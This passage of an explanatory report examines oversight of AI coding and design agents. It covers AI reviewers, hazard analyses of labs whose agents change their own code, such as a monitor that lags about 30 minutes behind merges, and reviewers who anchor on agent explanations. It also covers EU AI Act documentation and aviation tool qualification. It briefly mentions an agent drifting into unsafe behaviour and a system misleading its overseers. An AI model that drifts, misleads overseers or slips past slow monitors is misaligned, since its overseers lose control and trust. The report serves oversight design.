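The loss would matter less if AI found the faults that people miss, and there is good evidence that it finds some. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Anthropic also found that Claude would have caught some of the bugs its engineers had missed.

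But AI reviewers tended to repeat one another. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI therefore loses little variety, but replacing both loses a lot. Three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel discussed, but made only 46.3% of its specific criticisms.

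*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports how people regarded the AI reviews they received in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, and 53.9% found them useful. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

Scientific papers differ from software, where a reviewer can also run tests. Still, these results favour adding an AI reviewer to human ones. The company in He and colleagues' study did this for many changes, but for others it used only AI review.

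### When every check works as planned

Reviewers also depend on the organisation around them. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a team that includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, studied a typical AI company whose coding agents can change its own software. They pieced together a description of this company from what the leading developers have published. They then applied three methods from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which look for accidents that can happen without any single part failing:

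- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats published documents as the plan of a system. For each safety duty, it asks who carries it out, what information they receive and how they coordinate with others.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls whom, from the safety staff through the engineers and agents down to the code. It asks how each command could cause harm, for instance by coming too late.
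- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how small, acceptable variations in everyday work could combine to cause trouble.

A STECA analysis found four duties that the public documents assign to nobody: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents name somebody who can extend a model's use before an audit but nobody who can cut it back. A company may well have assigned these duties privately, but an outside auditor can't tell whether it has.

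An STPA analysis identified ways a correct order to stop an agent could arrive after the damage was done. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's automatic monitor reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, an engineer may already have merged the change.

The findings from FRAM apply most directly to reviewers. An agent submits its code with an explanation, so the reviewer tends to check whether the code matches the explanation and may not ask whether it was the right thing to build. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. Agents mostly describe their changes accurately, so reviewers have little reason to change this habit.

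A second problem builds up over months, as an agent's wrong assumptions can become part of the standard by which people and other agents judge its work. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that all of the electricity company's customers pay monthly. It writes code on that assumption, then a test that expects twelve bills a year. The next agent reads both before starting its task. When an engineer later adds quarterly billing, the test fails, and the new code looks like the mistake.

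Safeguards can also weaken at the same time. Staff grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged as the number of changes grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew too slowly to keep each reviewer's load from doubling.

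Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal records, so they identified possible hazards without confirming that they occur. They used language models to suggest some of the hazards and did not rank them by likelihood. To find out which hazards do occur, they recommend that companies track figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the delay between an alert and a response, and the volume of AI-written changes per reviewer. Companies would publish summaries and show the full data to an auditor in confidence.

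### Knowledge of why the system is as it is

A brilliant engineer who joins the electricity company tomorrow won't know why its assistant asks customers how long they expect to stay at their address before it offers a fixed-term contract, even if the company gives her time to review the assistant. The company added that question after a customer who was about to move house had to pay an exit fee.

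Suppose a design agent later removes the question because it makes conversations longer. None of the tests includes a customer who is about to move, so they all pass. The reviewer sees a sensible explanation and a shorter conversation, and approves the change. Nobody reverts it, because the assistant still works, and the company loses a requirement it had learned from a real mistake.

People who delegate writing code seem to know less about the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote programs with AI help and 26 without. Those with AI got better marks (0.89 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1), but immediately afterwards only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% couldn't recall any line at all, compared with 4%. The students without AI spent nearly twice as long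 on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Remembering a line also differs from knowing the reason for it.

Professionals gave Dhanorkar and colleagues similar accounts. One had trouble changing even a font size because it took so long to understand the code an agent had written. But He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which later developers could extend software equally well whether or not its original developers had used AI.

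Companies lost this kind of knowledge long before AI, whenever an engineer left without writing down her reasons. Agents could help, because they can record every attempt, as ADIAS does with its list of faults, and can look through years of records to find where a rule came from. But they can only find a reason that somebody recorded, and there may never have been one for a design that a search chose for its score.

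### What companies could do

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in six groups. Most of them protect time, attention or skill:

| Group | Examples | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's; the agent waits for explicit approval before a consequential step | independent judgement |
| Choice of decisions | fixed limits on what the agent may do alone; related changes in one batch; automatic checks where no judgement is needed | time |
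| Monitoring of reviewers | warnings when approvals get faster as changes get more complex; planted errors | attention, by revealing when it fails |
| Training | regular work without AI; practice in recognising one's own fatigue | skill |
| Workload | breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | attention |
| Roles | expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval and have no targets for volume | time and independence |

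Recording a view before reading the agent's explanation directly addresses the problem of that explanation. Regular work without AI resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She observed that operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

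Planted errors are more awkward to use. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this problem by telling reviewers about each planted error afterwards. It would also need to plant many errors, since a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true success rate between about 56% and 94%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could misuse such monitoring to judge employees, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

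They haven't tested the remedies together. Giving reviewers enough time to comment on 39% of changes again would also require the company in He and colleagues' study to nearly double its careful reviewing or accept fewer changes. Its reviewers commented on 65 of every 310 changes, and 39% would be 121.

In reply to people who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers need attention and skill to use these, and that an explanation can mislead. They are right about attention, but good records are still the only way to preserve the reasons for a design after the people who knew them have left. None of the six groups is aimed at preserving those reasons.

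Bainbridge argues that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. The electricity company could apply this by requiring its design agent to state why a rule exists before removing it. If neither the agent nor the records could supply a reason, the rule would stay until a person had looked into it.

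## What European AI law and aviation rules demand of an automated designer

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to document why they designed them as they did, and the bank in Lawrence's example will soon have to do this. The rules for aircraft software put more weight on proof. A manufacturer must either check what an automatic tool produces or show that the tool is reliable.

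### What the AI Act requires in writing

The Act sorts AI systems by use. Uses in which a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, count as high-risk. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements.

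The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. If the bank has a design agent build its loan system, the bank is the provider and must produce the documentation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection authority took a similar view of personal data in February 2026, saying that an agent's autonomy does not displace anyone's legal responsibility. The company that makes the underlying language model has separate duties, and the seller of the design agent may have to give the bank information, but the bank remains responsible for its documentation.

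Most of these requirements probably don't apply to the electricity company's assistant. It has to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but answering questions about tariffs is not a high-risk use. It could become high-risk if the company also let it judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, even if its design stayed the same.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

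### A documentation file for the loan system

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's design agent tried 400 designs on past loans, and that the bank then compared the best few on 2,000 held-out loans. The agent kept the code and scores of every design. The bank could fill in the main items of Annex IV as follows:

| Annex IV item | What the search record supplies | What a person has to supply |
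| --- | --- | --- |
| 1(a) Intended purpose | the instruction the agent received | which loans the system covers, and whether it decides or only advises |
| 2(a) Development steps and outside tools | the agent's version, the 400 designs and their order | any changes that staff made by hand |
| 2(b) Key design choices, rationale and assumptions | the alternatives and their scores | why the score is a good guide, and what the bank assumes about future applicants |
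| 2(b) What the system optimises for | the scoring formula | why a wrong refusal counts as much as a default |
| 2(b) Trade-offs | how the designs compared on everything the agent measured | which loss the bank found acceptable |
| 2(c) Architecture | the code, and the computing power used | a readable account of how the parts fit together |
| 2(d) Data | which files the agent used | how the bank chose those loans, and whom they leave out |
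| 2(e) Human oversight | nothing, unless the score covered it | who can overrule a refusal, and what they need to see |
| 2(g) Tests | procedures, logs and results | which groups to check for discrimination, and a dated signature |
| 4 Suitability of the metrics | nothing | the whole answer |
| 6 Changes | every version | which changes mattered, and why |

The rejected alternatives are the most useful part of the record. If the agent also kept a history of faults, as ADIAS does, the bank could give reasons for many later changes. appliedAI Institute's *Technical documentation* notes that such a file can also explain old design decisions to new staff.

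The record is least useful for decisions the bank made before the search began. For example, it lists the file of past loans but not the information about refused applicants missing from that file.

Nothing stops the bank from having the design agent write the right-hand column too. A language model could take a few seconds to write a plausible paragraph on why the metrics are suitable. But if it did so after the search, that reasoning would have played no part in choosing them. The head of lending could avoid this by writing down, before the agent starts, why she chose the score and what she would accept in exchange for accuracy. She would then have a dated record, and could sign the test reports knowing what they were meant to establish.

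The bank itself assesses whether its loan system meets the Act's requirements, so nobody outside the bank may read the file before the system starts rejecting applicants. Nannini and colleagues note that the authorities can demand documentation and source code, but until they do, the file is the designer's own account rather than an audit.

### Is "it scored highest" a rationale?

Annex IV doesn't define "rationale", so a bank could try to give the score as its reason for every choice. This has some merit, because the score may be the true reason, which is better than an invented one. Human engineers also choose components by running a benchmark and taking the winner. If the bank has explained why its metric is suitable and can show the alternatives, what is already in the file explains why it chose the top scorer.

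But Annex IV lists the suitability of the metrics as a separate item, which suggests that legislators wanted a justification for the metric as well as a score. Scores also often fail to show which of the leading designs is better. Suppose the winner judges 1,820 of the 2,000 held-out loans correctly and the runner-up 1,812, and that they disagree about 100 loans, of which the winner gets 54 right. Two equally good designs that disagreed about 100 loans would differ by at least eight correct answers about half the time.

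The bank therefore needs another reason to prefer one of them. If the runner-up predicts spare income with a single model that staff can explain to a refused applicant, while the winner combines three models, the bank might well choose the runner-up. It could then record that its staff can tell when to overrule the system and that it found no reliable difference in accuracy. This is a full rationale because it includes both what the bank wanted and what it was prepared to give up.

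The most sensible reading is that the score is enough for choices that affect only speed or cost, such as how the system stores its intermediate results, but not for choices that affect who suffers from the system's mistakes or whether anyone can correct them. Companies largely have to work this out themselves. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents.

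### When a redesign counts as a new system

If a design agent keeps improving the loan system after the bank has put it into service, the bank has to know which changes are substantial modifications. Article 3(23) defines these as changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose.

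The agent's monthly adjustments to the approval threshold are not a substantial modification if they stay within limits that the bank tested and described beforehand. Annex IV provides for such planned changes. Using pharmacy purchases to predict spending would be an unplanned change that could lead the system to discriminate against people who are ill, so the bank would probably have to assess the system again. Merging the two forecasts into one is harder to classify because it might make the system more accurate but leave staff less able to see what went wrong.

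Redesign can also change who is responsible. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A bank that buys a loan system and lets its own design agent reorganise it could unintentionally take on the seller's duties, including documentation.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish between systems that pick tools from a documented list, which the provider can assess in advance, and systems whose behaviour drifts in unplanned ways as they accumulate memories or find new uses for their tools. The simulated customer-service agent that became unsafe after 60 rounds of conversations would be an example of such drift. To detect drift, they recommend saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment.

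They conclude that nobody can lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. They presented this in April 2026 as the current legal position, but after the postponement it will not affect the loan system until December 2027. It is also their interpretation, not a court ruling. The reasoning is convincing, though, because a provider who can't tell how a system has changed can't show that the first assessment still applies.

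European product law is hard to apply to a system that changes continually, because it treats a product as a series of distinct versions. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Commission's general test for modified products was meant for separate software updates. A system that redesigns itself a little every day may never make a single change large enough to count under that test, yet after a year it may have little in common with the system the bank assessed.

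### Gaps for systems of many agents

Companies normally rely on technical standards to interpret such a law in practice. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act, the authorities presume that the company meets the requirements that standard covers. When Nannini and colleagues wrote, only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had been through public consultation. The committees hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

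International standards already cover some of the same subjects, but they do not fit multi-agent systems well. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, includes a way to identify the people a system affects. Nannini and colleagues point out that it has no method for doing this when an orchestrator delegates to other agents. Suppose the bank's orchestrator creates a sub-agent to confirm an applicant's rent, and the sub-agent emails her landlord. The landlord now knows that she has applied for a loan, but an assessment of the orchestrator might not list either of them as affected by the email.

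Another draft standard, ISO/IEC 42105, covers human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, it is written for a single system that presents separate results to a human reviewer. In a multi-agent system, most results go to other agents. A loan officer who sees only the final recommendation would oversee only the last step of a process whose earlier steps may have differed for every applicant.

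A company can meet the Act's requirements without these standards, but it has to justify its own method. A fixed design makes this much easier because the bank can list its agents, what each one does and whom it contacts.

### Aviation's rule for tools

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. It sets objectives, such as checking code against its requirements, that become stricter from level D, where a failure would have minor effects, to level A, where a failure could cause a crash. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check the software. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), accepts both standards as one way to satisfy European aviation law. EASA also lets manufacturers propose another method if it is equally safe.

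*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an educational paper by the user group Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a manufacturer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it can be relied on for that purpose in that system. The rule covers tools that produce requirements and architecture as well as code, so it would apply to a design agent.

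The paper's example is a program that turns diagrams into code. Engineers don't need to qualify the program if they review its code against the diagrams. If they skip that review for level A software, they must qualify the program at TQL-1, the highest of five tool qualification levels. They usually don't need to qualify a compiler, which translates code into processor instructions, because they test the translated software anyway.

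The level depends on the damage the tool could do and on the level of the software:

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| miss an error, when engineers also use its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

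A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Most tools are TQL-5, and for these the manufacturer needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification, which is to ensure that the tool provides confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces.

The AI Act has no such rule for the bank's design agent. The bank must describe how it used the agent but doesn't have to prove that the agent is reliable. The aviation rule concerns whether an error could get in or go unnoticed, not why the designer preferred one sound architecture to another.

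### Why a language model fits neither route easily

A language model can write different code each time it receives the same request. This matters less if engineers verify the output, since the code doesn't change after that. They also need to verify only the version that will fly, not the candidates that a design agent discarded.

Verification uses up much of the time that automation saves. Suppose a language model writes 5,000 lines of code and engineers review 100 lines an hour, so the review takes 50 hours. If a requirement then changes, a conventional code generator might alter 100 lines, which take one hour to review, while a language model that starts again might rewrite 3,000 lines, which take another 30 hours. Engineers can reduce the review time by having the model edit only the relevant passage, but they still need the skill to check it.

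Qualifying the model would avoid the reviews, but the evidence is hard to get. At the higher levels, a manufacturer must show how the tool was developed, and a company that rents a language model rarely knows much about its training. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says in a separate paper that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the manufacturer must also qualify the tools used to build or check the tool if nobody verified their output. For a language model, those could include the programs that filtered its training data and the other models that graded its answers.

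Testing can't easily make up for this. Even after 3,000 sample tasks without an error, the model could still fail on about one task in 1,000, so two of its next 2,000 functions might be wrong. Freezing the model and removing its random choices would make its output repeatable, but it could still repeat mistakes, and a small change in the wording of a request might still produce very different code. Each update would also create a new version of the tool, whose impact the manufacturer should analyse under EASA's guidance. A design agent that rewrites itself would therefore need this analysis repeatedly.

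The rule also applies to a second language model used as the checker, because that model replaces a required human check and so needs qualification itself. Its qualification would be less demanding, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. A manufacturer could plant errors in real code and show that the model finds more of them than human reviewers do. The manufacturer would also have to show that the checker doesn't overlook the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code.

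A more promising approach is to have an unqualified AI write the code and a qualified conventional program check it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software lists this among the questions DO-330 answers. A proof checker, for example, could confirm that a program never divides by zero, whoever wrote it. As with Flint's sorting program, this works only for requirements that somebody can state exactly.

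The rule gives the least protection when AI writes the requirements, because engineers verify code against them, and code that correctly implements a wrong requirement will pass. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a system that uses specially trained language models to write requirements for aircraft software. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a review of language models in safety-critical engineering, warns that the models are still prone to errors and that their work may not meet the necessary standard.

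### What aviation regulators are working on

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the existing rule to AI tools. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on the output for a safety-related activity without verifying it, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA didn't explain in the paper how an organisation could qualify a large language model.

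Most of EASA's recent work concerns AI that helps to operate aircraft or manage air traffic. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a third version of its technical guidance for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which no person needs to be present. This work is more relevant to the safety of a learned autopilot than to that of an ordinary autopilot program that an AI wrote.

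Standards for the tools themselves may arrive sooner. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also mention a joint European and American aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for publication at the end of 2026.

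### Should legislators write new rules now?

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball observes that American law doesn't require anyone to explain or test AI systems that other AI systems engineered. He doesn't want legislators to add such requirements yet. He doubts they could design good standards, thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse, and expects more advanced AI to change both what such standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

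Ball would rather have auditors check what companies already promise. Laws in California and New York require large AI developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from AI they use internally, but neither law provides for anyone to verify that developers follow their plans. Ball compares this to company accounts without auditors. He estimates from an AI tool's analysis of company filings that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average.

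The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties while the standards were still unfinished, which gives his doubts some support. Aviation is a better example of rules working. DO-330 dates from 2011, long before anyone used a language model to write software, yet its central rule still applies because it depends on what a tool replaces rather than how the tool works. Industry experts wrote DO-330 and regulators then accepted it, much as Ball expects good AI standards to develop.

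His comparison with accounting also has a weak point. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed standards. If automated design has no such standards, an auditor can only check a company against its own plan, and a company that promised very little will pass easily.

In October 2026, lawyers at Katten proposed in the National Law Review that companies make a senior person accountable for each highly autonomous AI system. They took the idea from financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated trading. The supervisor would need the authority to pause the system and would have to understand it well enough to know when to do so. The company would keep written procedures for monitoring the system, and the duties would increase with the system's autonomy.

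The lawyers share Ball's dislike of detailed technical rules and also want outside reviewers. They want regulators to specify what must not happen, such as a system misleading its overseers, and leave companies to show how they prevent it. Their main addition is a person with a strong reason to ask questions. At the bank, this could be the head of lending, who would insist on seeing the rejected designs if her name were on the file.

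A named supervisor can also become a scapegoat. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis which warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. To guard against this, the bank would have to give the head of lending time, expert staff and the power to reject the highest-scoring design.

The Katten lawyers also suggest that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. They don't say whether one approval could cover a whole search. If a supervisor spent half an hour on each of 1,000 changes, approval would take 500 hours. She could instead approve only the starting conditions and the version that goes into service, giving each a full day, but she would have to rely on tests and records for everything in between.
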